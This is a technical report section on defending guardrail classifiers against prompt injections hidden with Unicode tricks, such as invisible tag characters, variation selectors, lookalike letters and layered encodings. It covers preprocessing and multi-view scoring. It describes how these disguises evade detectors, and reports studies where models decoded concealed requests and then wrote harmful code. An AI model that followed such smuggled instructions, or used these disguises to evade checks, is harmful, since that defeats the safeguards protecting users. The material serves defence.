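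One of the detectors caught only 38% of the prompt injections in their original form, without hidden characters, so many of its later misses may reflect a weak classifier. An assessor needs this baseline before attributing misses to Unicode or the tokenizer.

Training can greatly improve detection when the tokens retain some sign of the alteration. In *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, Mashaido and Das (2026) trained three BERT-family detectors on 40,000 examples, a quarter of which had alterations such as lookalike letters, zero-width characters, emoji and fragments of instructions. All three detectors were about 99% accurate.

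This result suggests that missing training examples explain some failures, but the test was easy. Mashaido and Das generated the clean sentences from templates and used the same kinds of alteration for training and testing. The altered texts also contained other clues, so the detectors could succeed even if BERT's cleaning deleted the zero-width characters.

Mashaido and Das also measured distances between one detector's final internal representations of texts. Pairs of clean and altered texts were 24.34 apart on average, but the closest pair was only 1.02 apart. Pairs of clean texts were 1.71 apart on average, so at least one altered text was closer to a clean text than clean texts are to each other on average. Mashaido and Das interpret the small minimum as a weakness that high accuracy conceals.

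The published averages are consistent with about 4% of the altered texts lying among the clean ones and the rest lying far away. The detector's error rate was 0.7% across four equally large classes. If all the errors were altered texts, they would make up 2.8% of that class. Many of the texts that seem to reveal a concealed weakness may therefore be ones the detector misclassified. BERT's cleaning might even have removed every alteration from some of them, in which case more training could not have helped.

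*Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier. Six kinds of alteration, including lookalike letters and extra spaces, changed 8.7% of the classifier's predictions on 520 prompts. Restoring the text to a more ordinary form before classification reduced this to 3.0% without retraining the classifier. For lookalike letters, the share fell to zero.

The classifier could therefore recognise much of the content once it arrived in a familiar form. This does not show that the original tokens had lost the content, because restoring ordinary letters would help just as much if the tokens had kept the content but were unfamiliar to the classifier. *Baszta* also acknowledges that its method was tested only on alterations the developers could generate themselves, not on an attacker who adapts to it.

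More training data cannot make up for characters that the tokenizer loses. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of T5, a Google language model whose tokenizer cannot represent curly braces, which makes the model poorly suited to many programming languages. Because the braces are missing from its input, training on more code would not teach it where they belong.

TokSuite's own results are less clear about the cause. Commercial-scale models had far more training than the TokSuite models but were only modestly more robust to the altered questions. TokSuite concludes that tokenizer design matters more than the amount of training. But general training may include few examples of a particular alteration, and RoBERTa's recovery in Aluguvelly's emoji study shows how much targeted examples can help when the tokenizer preserves the text. The off-the-shelf tokenizers in TokSuite also differ in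 several ways, so comparing them rarely identifies which feature caused a failure.

### Comparing tokens to find the cause

An assessor can tell these causes apart by comparing the tokens for three versions of the running example: the clean line, the line with the hidden "hello", and a line with another five-letter word, such as "peace", hidden in the same place. All three should go through the classifier's complete preprocessing, with truncation turned off at first.

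| Comparison | Same tokens | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Clean line and hidden "hello", without truncation | Preprocessing lost every sign of the hidden word | Some sign of the hidden word survived |
| Hidden "hello" and hidden "peace", without truncation | The letters were lost, though a placeholder may remain | At least some information about the letters survived |
| Hidden "hello" with and without truncation | Truncation had no effect | Truncation removed something, possibly the hidden word |

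The second comparison uses words of equal length because some tokenizers insert one unknown token for each hidden character. If the words had different lengths, the number of unknown tokens could differ even though the tokenizer lost every letter.

If the clean and doctored lines produce identical tokens, more training cannot help the classifier tell them apart. If the tokens distinguish different hidden words and truncation doesn't remove them, the problem is in the network. Training on hidden text may then help, although a very small network might still have trouble learning it.

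Suppose a classifier misses 80 of 100 messages with hidden attacks. The assessor could divide the misses as follows:

- 15 attacks that the classifier also misses when they appear in plain text
- 30 messages whose tokens are identical to those of the clean version, even without truncation
- 10 messages whose tokens differ from the clean version only until truncation removes the hidden part
- 5 messages in which unknown tokens replace the hidden letters
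- 20 messages in which the hidden letters reach the network intact

The detection rate is 20% however the misses are divided, but each kind of miss needs a different remedy. Training on examples of hidden text could plausibly teach the classifier to read the last 20. It might also teach the classifier to treat the unknown tokens in the 5 as suspicious, but the classifier could not recover the text they replaced. The 30 lost in preprocessing need a change to that step or a separate check on the raw text, and the 10 that fall outside the window need a longer window or a scan in segments.

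Some of the 15 attacks that the classifier misses in plain text may also lose their hidden letters in the tokenizer. The developer would have to fix both problems to catch those attacks.

The assessor needs the exact tokenizer and settings that the deployed classifier uses. Llama Prompt Guard 2 uses a modified tokenizer, so testing the base model's tokenizer would not be enough.

Some commercial guardrails return only a label, so customers can't compare the token sequences for the clean and doctored lines themselves. Identical labels prove little, because two different token sequences can easily receive the same label. A customer could ask the supplier to run the comparison, or add its own check on the raw text before it reaches the guardrail.

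## Finding, removing and decoding hidden characters before tokenization

An operator who can't change a guardrail classifier's tokenizer can still inspect the text before tokenization. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses between the stages of language-model systems, argues that safety controls come too late if they start after tokenization. It recommends checking both the raw input and a cleaned copy, and raising an alert if cleaning removed control or format characters.

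Besides raising an alert, a preprocessing layer can recover text from tag characters and restore disguised letters, so that the classifier receives ordinary words. The hard part is doing this without corrupting emoji or messages in Persian, Hindi or Russian.

### The steps

The pseudocode below outlines such a layer, which treats any invisible character outside a valid sequence as misplaced.

```
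prepare(bytes):
    raw = bytes decoded as strict UTF-8, or reject the input
    text = raw
    log = rare and invisible code points in raw, by category

    repeat up to MAX_PASSES times:
        previous = text
        decode HTML entities, URL escapes and Base64 in text
        find valid emoji, variation and joiner sequences and protect them
        copy the letters of misplaced tag characters to the end of text
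        delete misplaced invisible characters
        apply NFKC outside the protected sequences
        add every change to log
        if text is longer than MAX_LENGTH: reject the input
        if text == previous: leave the loop

    if the last pass changed text: flag the input
    key = text with lookalikes mapped
    return raw, text, key, log
```

The layer starts by rejecting invalid UTF-8 because programs repair it in different ways. One may drop the invalid bytes and another may replace them with U+FFFD, so the classifier and the protected model could receive different texts.

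The inventory of code points should use Unicode's list of default-ignorable characters as well as the general categories, since no single category covers every invisible character.

The layer repeats its steps because one change can expose text that needs another. For example, an "h" that has been URL-encoded twice can arrive as `%2568`. The first pass turns this into `%68` and the second into "h". A third pass changes nothing, so the loop ends.

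Limits on passes and text length stop an attacker from using the cleaning layer to waste time and memory. Cleaning can make text longer. For example, NFKC turns the single Arabic character U+FDFA into 18 characters.

Base64, which represents arbitrary bytes as letters and digits, needs an extra check because ordinary words can be valid Base64. "Have", the first word of the running example, decodes to the bytes 1D, AB and DE. These are not valid UTF-8, so the layer should leave the word alone. A minimum length for Base64 strings would prevent most other accidental decoding.

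*Unvalidated Trust* recommends logging every dropped or remapped code point. Each log entry should give the position of the change, the original code points and what replaced them. The paper also recommends requiring approval when risky code points appear near code or database queries.

### Separating valid sequences from misplaced characters

Deleting every invisible character would damage ordinary text. The first three examples in the table come from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (UTS #39, 2026).

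| Original | After deleting its invisible characters |
|---|---|
| Persian for "a letter" | Persian for "names of" |
| Malayalam for "eyewitness" | A misspelling |
| "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala | "Sri" takes an unacceptable form |
| Flag of England | Black flag |
| Family emoji | Separate people |

To avoid this damage, the layer can compare each invisible character and its neighbours with Unicode's published lists and rules.

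| Characters | Valid use | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | Black flag, region code and terminator | `emoji-sequences.txt` |
| Emoji variation selectors | One listed emoji and one selector | `emoji-variation-sequences.txt` |
| Other variation selectors | One listed character and one selector | Unicode's standardized list and Ideographic Variation Database |
| Joiners in emoji | A listed combination | `emoji-zwj-sequences.txt` |
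| Joiners in words | Positions where they normally affect spelling or shape | UTS #39 |

The Unicode Consortium's August 2026 draft of its emoji standard includes a short search pattern for possible emoji. The pattern is deliberately loose, so it can't replace the emoji lists. If the hidden "hello" in the running example ended with a terminator, the pattern would match the smiling face and all six tag characters as one possible emoji. The lists would still exclude it because a valid tag sequence must start with a black flag and contain a real region code.

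Some valid sequences are missing from `emoji-sequences.txt`. The draft accepts tag sequences for regions such as California and Normandy, but recommends only England, Scotland and Wales for general use. An operator who allows only those three would treat California's flag as misplaced and decode it to "usca", which should do little harm in the classifier's copy. The draft also limits a tag sequence to 32 code points. The flag and terminator use two of these, which leaves room for 30 hidden letters, so the length limit alone doesn't give much protection.

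The lists need regular updates. The chess pawn, for example, was not an emoji in version 5.0 of the emoji standard but was one in version 11.0. A layer with an outdated list could mistake a new emoji sequence for an attack.

Joiners in words need rules rather than a list, because they can occur in any number of words. UTS #39 allows them in three contexts:

- A non-joiner may separate two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian.
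- A non-joiner may follow a consonant and virama if another letter comes next, as in Malayalam.
- A joiner may follow a consonant and virama unless a dependent vowel sign comes next, as in Sinhala.

These rules would keep the joiners in all three words in the first table and detect a joiner between two English letters. The Unicode Consortium expects the tests to add no significant delay because joiners are rare.

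The three rules are meant for identifiers such as usernames and don't fit ordinary writing exactly. They exclude some patterns, listed by the Unicode Consortium, in which a joiner normally changes a word's appearance. In Tamil they allow too much, since most of the sequences they permit look the same with or without the joiner. A single joiner that breaks the rules is therefore worth logging, and perhaps removing from the classifier's copy, but it is weak evidence of an attack.

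### Decoding tag characters and flagging variation selectors

Subtracting hexadecimal E0000 from a tag character's code point gives the matching ASCII code point. The five tag characters in the doctored line become 68, 65, 6C, 6C and 6F, which spell "hello". The same subtraction would turn the terminator, U+E007F, and the old language tag, U+E0001, into control characters, so the decoder should log these two without converting them.

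The layer copies the five letters to the end of the line, after a space, and deletes the tag characters. The classifier now receives

"Have a lovely day 🙂 hello".

This has 25 code points and 28 bytes, compared with 24 and 42 for the doctored line. More importantly, "hello" is now ordinary text that any English tokenizer can represent. The clean line passes through unchanged, and a line with a hidden "peace" ends in "peace". All three lines now have different tokens, even with the BERT normaliser that had deleted the hidden word.

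The correct label is still "benign", but the log keeps the five misplaced tag characters as a warning sign.

Copying the hidden letters to the end of the text, rather than decoding them in place, restores the visible words and preserves the hidden letters. In the phishing emails that Microsoft described, tag characters interrupted words such as "funding", and decoding them in place would leave extra letters in the middle of the word. Copying them to the end also brings together letters that someone has scattered through a message.

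Appending the decoded letters to the end of the text splits any word that has both visible and hidden letters. An operator can use the positions in the log to build a second version with the decoded letters in their original places. If the classifier truncates long inputs, the operator should also scan the decoded letters separately, because truncation normally removes the end of the text.

Variation selectors don't correspond to letters, so anyone who uses them to carry text has to choose a private code, and the receiving model has to have that code or infer it. A decoder that applied the wrong code would give the classifier meaningless text, which it might well label as safe.

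The layer can detect a long run of selectors without decoding it. A variation sequence consists of one character and one selector, so a second selector in a row is invalid. UTS #39 has a similar rule for display names in email addresses, which forbids more than four nonspacing marks in a row or the same mark twice in a row. Variation selectors are nonspacing marks, so the rule catches any run of five or more.

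Ordinary software may not reveal such a run. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Variation Sequences*, a program that doesn't support variation sequences should search, sort and parse text as if the selectors were absent. The detector therefore has to examine the code points rather than rely on a general search function.

A run of variation selectors isn't proof of malice, since outside groups have proposed using them to attach invisible metadata to plain text. After those proposals, the Unicode Consortium decided to clarify which uses of selectors are acceptable. A single stray selector is even weaker evidence, because old messages can contain one in an emoji with a skin tone, and the draft emoji standard lets software accept this. A reasonable policy would log a single misplaced selector and flag a run.

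### Removing, decoding, flagging or rejecting

The four possible responses have different costs.

| Response | What the classifier receives for the doctored line | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | "Have a lovely day 🙂" | Restores words that invisible characters interrupt | Hides the content and the warning sign unless a log keeps them |
| Decode | "Have a lovely day 🙂 hello" | The classifier can judge the content | Works only for characters with defined meanings |
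| Flag | The original line, with a separate warning | Also covers variation selectors | Someone or some rule has to act on the warning |
| Reject | Nothing | Stops every message that breaks the rule | Blocks legitimate users when the rule is wrong |

An operator can handle different invisible characters in different ways. It makes sense to decode misplaced tag characters, flag runs of variation selectors, and reject invalid UTF-8 and text that exceeds the length limit. A service that accepts only short English commands could also reject every misplaced invisible character, but a public chatbot that did this would frustrate people who had copied text from a badly formatted web page.

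*Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), focuses mainly on removing hidden characters. In its example, an assistant summarises an email and also follows a hidden instruction to delete the user's inbox. AWS provides sample Java and Python code that deletes tag characters before the text reaches a model. AWS acknowledges that this turns some flag emojis into black flags, but considers the effect on most businesses small.

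AWS warns that deleting tag characters in a single pass may not be enough in Java, which stores text as UTF-16. UTF-16 represents each character above U+FFFF as two units called surrogates, a high one followed by a low one. If the input contains two high surrogates followed by two low ones, the middle two can form a tag character, which the program deletes. The outer two are then adjacent and can form another tag character, which the program misses because it has already moved past that point.

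AWS's Java code repeats its removal pass until the text stops changing. It also deletes any unpaired surrogate, partly because some models can rebuild a character from adjacent surrogates. This deletion makes one pass enough, because no unpaired surrogates remain to form a new character. Repeating the pass does no harm and protects against mistakes if someone later edits the code.

Python treats each code point as one character, so deleting a tag character can't join two surrogates into a new tag character. Strict UTF-8 decoding prevents the problem in both languages because UTF-8 doesn't allow surrogates. But reading JSON escape codes after decoding may create loose surrogates, so the program should then check the text again.

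AWS's Java sample shortens each code point to its last 16 bits before testing whether it is a surrogate, so it mistakes some valid characters for surrogates. The code would delete rare Chinese characters between U+2D800 and U+2DFFF, along with symbols for writing sign languages from U+1D800 upwards. Testing the whole code point would fix this.

As an alternative, AWS suggests a "denied topic" in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a commercial guardrail service. A denied topic can detect or block a message but doesn't clean it, and AWS advises checking for false alarms on normal traffic. One of the two suggested topics is meant to cover tag characters written as surrogate pairs, but all five sample phrases decode to variation selectors. For example, the pair DB40 and DD41 encodes U+E0141, whereas the tag character for capital "A" is DB40 and DC41. An operator who copies the configuration should correct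 the samples and test the result with both kinds of character.

The Java and Python samples solve the problem AWS describes, but they leave variation selectors and joiners in place, so they don't filter all invisible text.

### Mapping lookalike characters

Normalisation can't convert a Cyrillic "о" to its Latin lookalike, so matching the two requires separate data. *Stringalign* (2026), a tool for evaluating transcription software, points to two Unicode lists. The file `confusables.txt` includes characters that are merely similar, while `intentional.txt` lists only those that are often identical in a typeface designed consistently across scripts.

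UTS #39 uses the larger list to compute a "skeleton" for a string. Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton. For text that runs from left to right, the procedure has four steps:

1. Apply NFD.
2. Delete default-ignorable characters.
3. Replace each character with its prototype, the standard representative of its lookalikes.
4. Apply NFD again.

If "hello" contains a Cyrillic "е", step 3 replaces that letter with a Latin "e", so the skeleton is "hello". Right-to-left text needs extra steps first to put the characters in display order.

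Step 2 also deletes tag characters, so the clean and doctored lines have the same skeleton. The layer must therefore decode hidden text before it computes a skeleton. Library code may differ from the standard. One Rust library, whose source is on Code Browser, applies steps 1, 3 and 4 but skips step 2, so a joiner inside "hello" would remain in the skeleton and prevent a match.

Skeletons are for comparison only. The Unicode Consortium likens them to hash codes and warns that they can change between versions of Unicode. Converting text to a skeleton turns the digit "1" into a lower-case "l" and "m" into "rn", so "com" and "corn" have the same skeleton. The developer paultendo describes a project that omits the "m" to "rn" mapping to reduce false matches. Skeletons are useful for checking a message against a list of forbidden phrases, if the phrases are converted too, but they would be unlike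 the training data of a classifier trained on ordinary English.

Lookalike mapping can also ruin text in other scripts. The open-source library translit, which converts and cleans text, includes a cleaning sequence for guardrails that turns "Москва", the Russian for Moscow, into "mocĸвa", which is neither Russian nor English. Discarding everything outside ASCII is worse, because it reduces the Russian for "Hello world" to a single space. The translit documentation recommends the guardrail sequence for matching text against rules and warns against using it to rewrite prompts.

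A developer can limit the damage by mapping only words that mix scripts. UTS #39 provides a test for this, based on the scripts each character can belong to. A word passes if all its characters share at least one script. "Москва" passes because every letter is Cyrillic, while "hello" with one Cyrillic letter fails. The test also has special entries for Japanese and Korean, which normally combine several scripts. It should run on each word separately, because a Russian sentence may include an English product name.

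This approach misses words made entirely of lookalikes, such as the Unicode Consortium's example of "scope" written wholly in Cyrillic letters. Flagging every word that has a lookalike in another script would catch it, but would also flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words. For web addresses, the Consortium suggests considering the context, so a Cyrillic version of "circle" is more suspicious before ".com" than before a Cyrillic ending. A guardrail could likewise treat a lone Cyrillic word in an English sentence as more suspicious, especially if its skeleton is an English word.

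### Why the order matters

NFKC normalisation alters some emoji, so it can matter whether they are processed first. In *Data interference*, Di Cristofaro (2025) describes preparing a year of Instagram posts from 13 fashion brands for language research. He converted emoji to names before applying NFKC because it would have altered 31 of them. For example, it would have turned the trademark sign into the letters "TM", and a search for the emoji would have missed it. Di Cristofaro calls his choice arbitrary, since another researcher might want the letters, and recommends keeping the original characters in metadata.

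translit's guardrail sequence uses the opposite order, with NFKC first and emoji conversion later. This loses little in a search for forbidden phrases, where "TM" is probably harmless.

Early normalisation can cause false alarms in a layer that validates sequences. The trademark emoji consists of the trademark sign, U+2122, and the variation selector U+FE0F. NFKC changes the sign to "TM" but keeps the selector, which then follows an "M" and looks misplaced. Lower-casing has a similar effect on the circled "M" emoji, because the Unicode Consortium defines no emoji variant for the circled "m". The layer should therefore find and protect valid sequences before it normalises or lower-cases the text.

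Lower-casing can also interfere with lookalike mapping. In "heIIo", a capital "I" replaces each "l". The skeleton procedure maps each "I" to "l" and gives "hello", but lower-casing first produces "heiio". For this reason, the project that paultendo describes computes the skeleton before removing case differences.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-generated text, uses yet another order. It replaces the lookalike characters listed in its own table, converts typographic punctuation to ASCII, applies NFKD, deletes combining marks, applies NFC, removes every format character and finally collapses repeated spaces. The paper calls this sequence idempotent, meaning that a second run should change nothing.

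Whether a second run changes the text depends on what the lookalike table contains. If the table includes the Ukrainian "і" but not "ї", the same letter with two dots, the first run doesn't replace "ї", but later steps remove its dots and leave "і". Only a second run would replace that "і" with a Latin "i". UTS #39 avoids this by applying NFD before it maps lookalikes. Repeating the whole sequence until nothing changes also works.

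BERT's normaliser removes every format character, which deletes hidden tag text. Deleting combining marks changes text in other languages. In Russian, for example, it turns "мой" ("my", with a singular noun) into "мои" ("my", with a plural noun). These steps may suit an English detector, but they would be a poor default for a multilingual guardrail.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* trains its detector on raw text and cleans only the live input, where cleaning proved an effective defence. An earlier version also cleaned the training data, which removed the altered examples that the detector was supposed to learn from. A guardrail developer could also clean only the live input, and should keep some hidden-text examples in the classifier's training data in case the preprocessing layer misses a new disguise.

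A preprocessing layer that runs its steps in the right order can still miss characters if its Unicode data is old. Di Cristofaro found that Sketch Engine, a program for studying collections of text, applied NFKC to most characters but missed a few variants of "c" and "q". Those variants were added to Unicode in 2021, so an outdated table is a likely cause.

### Using a language model to restore letters

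Fixed tables can't contain every possible lookalike character. Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, tested whether language models could restore the original letters. In the "direct" method, the model decided which characters to replace. In the "indirect" method, a program replaced every non-Latin character with a blank and the model filled in the blanks.

Cooper and colleagues added real lookalike spellings to 28,746 tweets and compared each method's output with the originals. They also used 700 real tweets that contained lookalikes and that people had written clean versions of. The table gives the average similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. Unidecode is a standard program that converts text to ASCII.

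| Method | Tweets with added lookalikes | Real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| NFKD | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Unidecode | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.96 | 0.89 |

GPT-4o-mini did best on both sets. Llama beat Unidecode on the first set but not on the real tweets, so a language model doesn't guarantee an improvement. The indirect method is weak when every letter in a word is a lookalike, because the model receives only blanks.

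The team then gave the real tweets to four hate-speech classifiers. On the unchanged tweets, the classifiers' F1 scores, which combine the share of hate speech detected with the share of flagged tweets that were actually hate speech, ranged from 0.24 to 0.52. When GPT-4o-mini cleaned the tweets directly, the scores rose to between 0.56 and 0.69, almost the same as with human cleaning.

Training on the unchanged tweets also raised the scores, to between 0.70 and 0.88. All four classifiers scored lower when they trained and ran on Llama's direct versions instead. Poor cleaning can therefore be worse than no cleaning if the classifier has had suitable training.

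Despite these results, a language model would be more useful as a guardrail's second check than as its first step. It could handle the few messages that a table can't resolve, or suggest new entries for the table. The tweets contained mainly Cyrillic lookalikes in English text, and Cooper and colleagues didn't compare their methods with UTS #39 skeletons. An instruction to replace every non-Latin character would also ruin a genuine Russian message. Calling another model takes time, and that model has its own tokenizer and might follow an instruction in the text it is supposed to clean.

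### What a current scanner covers

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) includes a coverage table for a scanner that checks product descriptions before a shopping agent reads them. The version below leaves out three kinds of text that the scanner also caught (other languages, code blocks and HTML comments) and adds a last row for characters the original table doesn't mention.

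| Disguise | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes | Caught |
| Zero-width characters, U+200B to U+200D | Caught |
| HTML entities | Caught |
| Full-width letters | Caught |
| Identifiers split across several fields | Partly caught |
| Base64 | Missed |
| URL-encoding | Missed |
| Several encodings in combination | Not tested |
| Tag characters and variation selectors | Not listed |

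"Caught" means that the scanner detected the attack without a separate decoding step, whether or not it recovered the text. The scanner combines keyword patterns, a comparison with harmless text and a search for clues such as the name of a payment tool, so it may have recognised the attack from a part that wasn't disguised.

Louck and colleagues recommend decoders for the two encodings their scanner missed. For combined encodings, they propose decoding the text repeatedly until it stops changing and scanning it after every pass. A layer that follows this advice has to keep the intermediate versions as well as the final one. It would have to join fields before scanning to catch identifiers split across them, because neither half looks suspicious alone.

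The scanner raised no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary shopping carts, but it wrongly blocked 6 of the 50 texts (12%) in a more varied set. Two were harmless policies in Hebrew, and the others were code samples and numbered instructions. With only 50 texts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 24%. The errors came mainly from the patterns the scanner applied to the words, so better Unicode rules wouldn't have prevented them. Decoding more text would give these patterns more text to match, so an operator should measure false alarms again after adding a decoder.

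People who know how a cleaning layer works can also choose disguises that it doesn't cover. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) tested a program that cleaned about 77 texts per second before tokenization. It worked best against zero-width characters, decorative fonts and Unicode lookalikes. Bitton and colleagues then asked security specialists to write hate speech that would evade it, and gave them its source code halfway through the session. Cleaning the resulting 98 examples raised the classifiers' average score only from 39.52% to 41.32%. Many of the specialists had used spelling mistakes and keyboard substitutions such as "@" for "a", which the program didn't try to correct.

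## Classifying several versions of a text and choosing which one the model receives

Cleaning a message restores words that invisible characters interrupt, but it can erase the only sign of tampering. The raw text keeps that sign, but the classifier may be unable to read what the hidden characters spell. Because no single version contains everything a guardrail classifier needs, an operator can give it several versions, or views, and then has to decide which one the protected model should receive.

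### Scoring four views

The preprocessing layer described above could produce these four views of a message:

| View | Contents | Doctored line |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | The text as received | "Have a lovely day 🙂" and five hidden tag characters |
| Cleaned | The raw text without misplaced invisible characters | "Have a lovely day 🙂" |
| Normalised | The cleaned text after NFKC and lookalike mapping | "Have a lovely day 🙂" |
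| Decoded | The cleaned text plus any decoded letters | "Have a lovely day 🙂 hello" |

The classifier scores each view separately, and the application blocks the message if the highest score reaches a threshold. If s is the classifier's score for one view, the score for the whole message is

S = max(s(raw), s(cleaned), s(normalised), s(decoded)).

Using the highest score across the versions works better than averaging the scores because a hidden attack may be readable in only one version. If the decoded version scores 0.99 and the other three score 0.01, the average is 0.255, and the message would pass at a threshold of 0.5. If every version has the same threshold, using the highest score catches every attack that any single version's score would catch.

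However, scoring the raw view may add nothing. If the classifier's tokenizer deletes tag characters, the raw and cleaned views have the same tokens and must get the same score, so a separate rule has to inspect the code points and flag the tag characters.

*Unvalidated Trust* recommends a dual-view check, which compares the raw input with a cleaned copy and is simpler than scoring four views. The paper also recommends testing tokenizer parity, meaning whether different parts of a system tokenize the same text the same way. Its experiments measured how models respond to attacks but did not measure how many attacks the dual-view check would stop.

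A difference between views is weak evidence by itself, because NFKC turns a one-character ellipsis into three full stops and the full-width commas of ordinary Chinese text into ASCII commas. An alert should therefore depend on what changed, and a misplaced tag character should count for much more than a full-width comma.

### False alarms and running time

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages in each view. The application blocks a harmless message if the classifier flags any of the four, so the overall false positive rate is at most

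4 × 1% = 4%.

If the classifier has a 1% false-alarm rate on each of four views, the combined rate is between 1% and 4%. It stays at 1% if the same messages cause false alarms in every view, and reaches 4% only if no message causes a false alarm in more than one view. If the errors are independent, the rate is about 3.9%, the same as for four segments of a long message. Views of the same message usually share most of their words, so the true rate is probably well below 3.9%.

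An operator could guarantee a total false-positive rate of at most 1% across four views by allowing each view only 0.25%, but the stricter thresholds would miss more attacks. It is usually better to take a large sample of ordinary messages, compute each message's highest score across the views, and set the threshold so that 1% of those scores exceed it. This accounts for the overlap between the views' errors.

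The application can also skip any view whose tokens match those of a view it has already scored. If 95% of messages have four identical views and the other 5% have four different ones, the average number of classifier passes is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15.

By the same calculation, the false positive rate is at most 1.15%. But the extra false alarms all fall on the 5%, for whom the rate could still be 4%. If these are mostly people who write in Chinese, an average over all users would hide the higher rate, so an operator should measure false alarms separately for each language.

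Messages with four different views also take longer to classify. At Meta's timings for a full window, four passes in sequence would take about 77 milliseconds with the smaller Llama Prompt Guard 2 and 370 with the larger. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports 50 to 90 milliseconds per pass for guards with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so four would take 200 to 360. Running the passes in parallel reduces the delay but requires the same amount of computation.

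### Four views in a rule-based defence

Rules can check four versions of a text much faster than a neural network can. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own system, CASCADE. It looks for planted instructions in text that passes through the protocol, which is a standard way for language models to use external tools.

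CASCADE's rule engine normalises the text, decodes common encodings and produces four views: the original, a normalised version, one with repeated characters compressed and one in lower case. It then applies 93 search patterns to all four. The median time was 0.63 milliseconds per input.

On 5,000 test inputs, the rule engine alone detected 61.05% of malicious inputs and wrongly flagged 6.05% of harmless ones. The audit did not run the engine with fewer views, so these figures don't show how much the extra views helped. Many of the missed attacks may have used wording that matched no pattern in any view.

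The complete system, which also compares the meaning of each input with known examples, detected 94.77% and had a false positive rate of 11.70%. However, it used a different rule module. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that this module by itself flagged 52.66% of harmless inputs, most of which later stages cleared. The improvement from 61% to 95% is therefore not evidence about the four views.

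The 94.77% detection rate includes every input that the system referred to a person for review, which was 68.5% of all traffic. If only outright blocks count, the rate falls to 0.80%. An operator who plans to send messages to a reviewer whenever two views differ should first estimate how many messages that would be.

### Giving the model the text that the classifier checked

If the classifier checks cleaned text but the protected model receives the raw text, the two again process different text. The effect is the same as when BERT's normaliser deletes the tag characters, except that here the operator's own preprocessing causes the mismatch.

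Programmers have long had a rule against a similar mistake. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses that dates from 2006, describes programs that validate an input before they canonicalise it (convert it to a standard form). In its example, a program accepts only file paths that begin with "/safe_dir/". The path "/safe_dir/../" passes this test but leads outside the permitted folder, because the two dots mean "go up one folder". The corrected program canonicalises the path before checking it.

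A guardrail has to follow the same order and also deliver the result it checked. With four views, the text that the model receives should be one of the four that the classifier scored. The cleaned view is usually the best choice, because each of the others has a serious drawback:

| View sent to the model | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Raw | The model receives all hidden text, including variation selectors that the layer could not decode |
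| Cleaned | The model receives the visible text with valid emoji and joiners, but no misplaced invisible characters |
| Normalised | The meaning can change, as when "2⁵" becomes "25" |
| Decoded | The model receives the hidden instruction in ordinary letters, which may make it easier to follow |

Cleaning can remove the character a user is asking about. A programmer may ask why two strings that look identical don't match, and the cause may be an invisible joiner. An application for programmers could instead replace each misplaced character with a visible label such as "[U+200D]" and have the classifier check that version.

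No program should change the text after the classifier has checked it. MITRE warns developers not to decode the same input twice, because the second decoding can create dangerous text that validation never checked. The preprocessing layer's loop may decode a message several times, but it finishes before the classifier runs. A web framework that decoded HTML entities again afterwards would reintroduce the weakness.

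*Unvalidated Trust* suggests detecting such changes in cached text with cryptographic digests, which are short fingerprints that change when the text does. An application could use the same method to confirm that the model receives exactly the text the classifier approved.

Some systems save time by sending the prompt to the guardrail classifier and the main model at once. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guardrail from Alibaba that works this way. In such a system, the application has to clean the prompt before making the two copies.

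A check can easily run on the wrong text, as happened in a test of CASCADE. One of the system's components is meant to inspect a model's replies for leaked passwords and keys. The test data contained no replies, so the system gave this component the first 100 characters of each input. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş attribute 27 blocked inputs to this error. Of these, 23 were harmless, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

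The rule in CWE-180 works best when the program that receives the checked text does no further decoding. A language model can decode text in ways that no preprocessing layer was built to handle. In one experiment in *Unvalidated Trust*, the prompt did not contain the request, and models had to reconstruct it through arithmetic. GPT-4o reconstructed it in all 100 trials and then wrote the kind of harmful code requested in 49. The figures were 100 and 56 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and 88 and 14 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

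None of the four views would have contained that request. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends treating whatever a model decodes as new, untrusted input and checking it again before the model acts on it.

### Cleaning web pages before a model reads them

Cleaning can reduce attacks even without a classifier if the model receives the cleaned text. Guo and Wei (2026) tested this in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's prompt. They built 6,200 pages in the style of social media, with instructions in zero-width characters or in four kinds of web markup, such as hidden text and image descriptions.

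The sanitisation defence removed or neutralised suspicious markup. The defence Guo and Wei call normalisation applied NFKC and removed control characters. The "all defences" setting used both, plus a prompt requiring the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence. The table shows how often the model followed the planted instruction. The last two columns come from a separate test on 2,350 real web pages.

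| Defence | Zero-width characters | Average of all five methods | Real pages, fixed attacks | Real pages, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 24.9% | 22.7% | 28.9% |
| Normalisation | 7.8% | 21.3% | 19.1% | 22.2% |
| Sanitisation | 23.0% | 13.1% | 12.0% | 15.8% |
| All defences | 4.2% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 5.4% |

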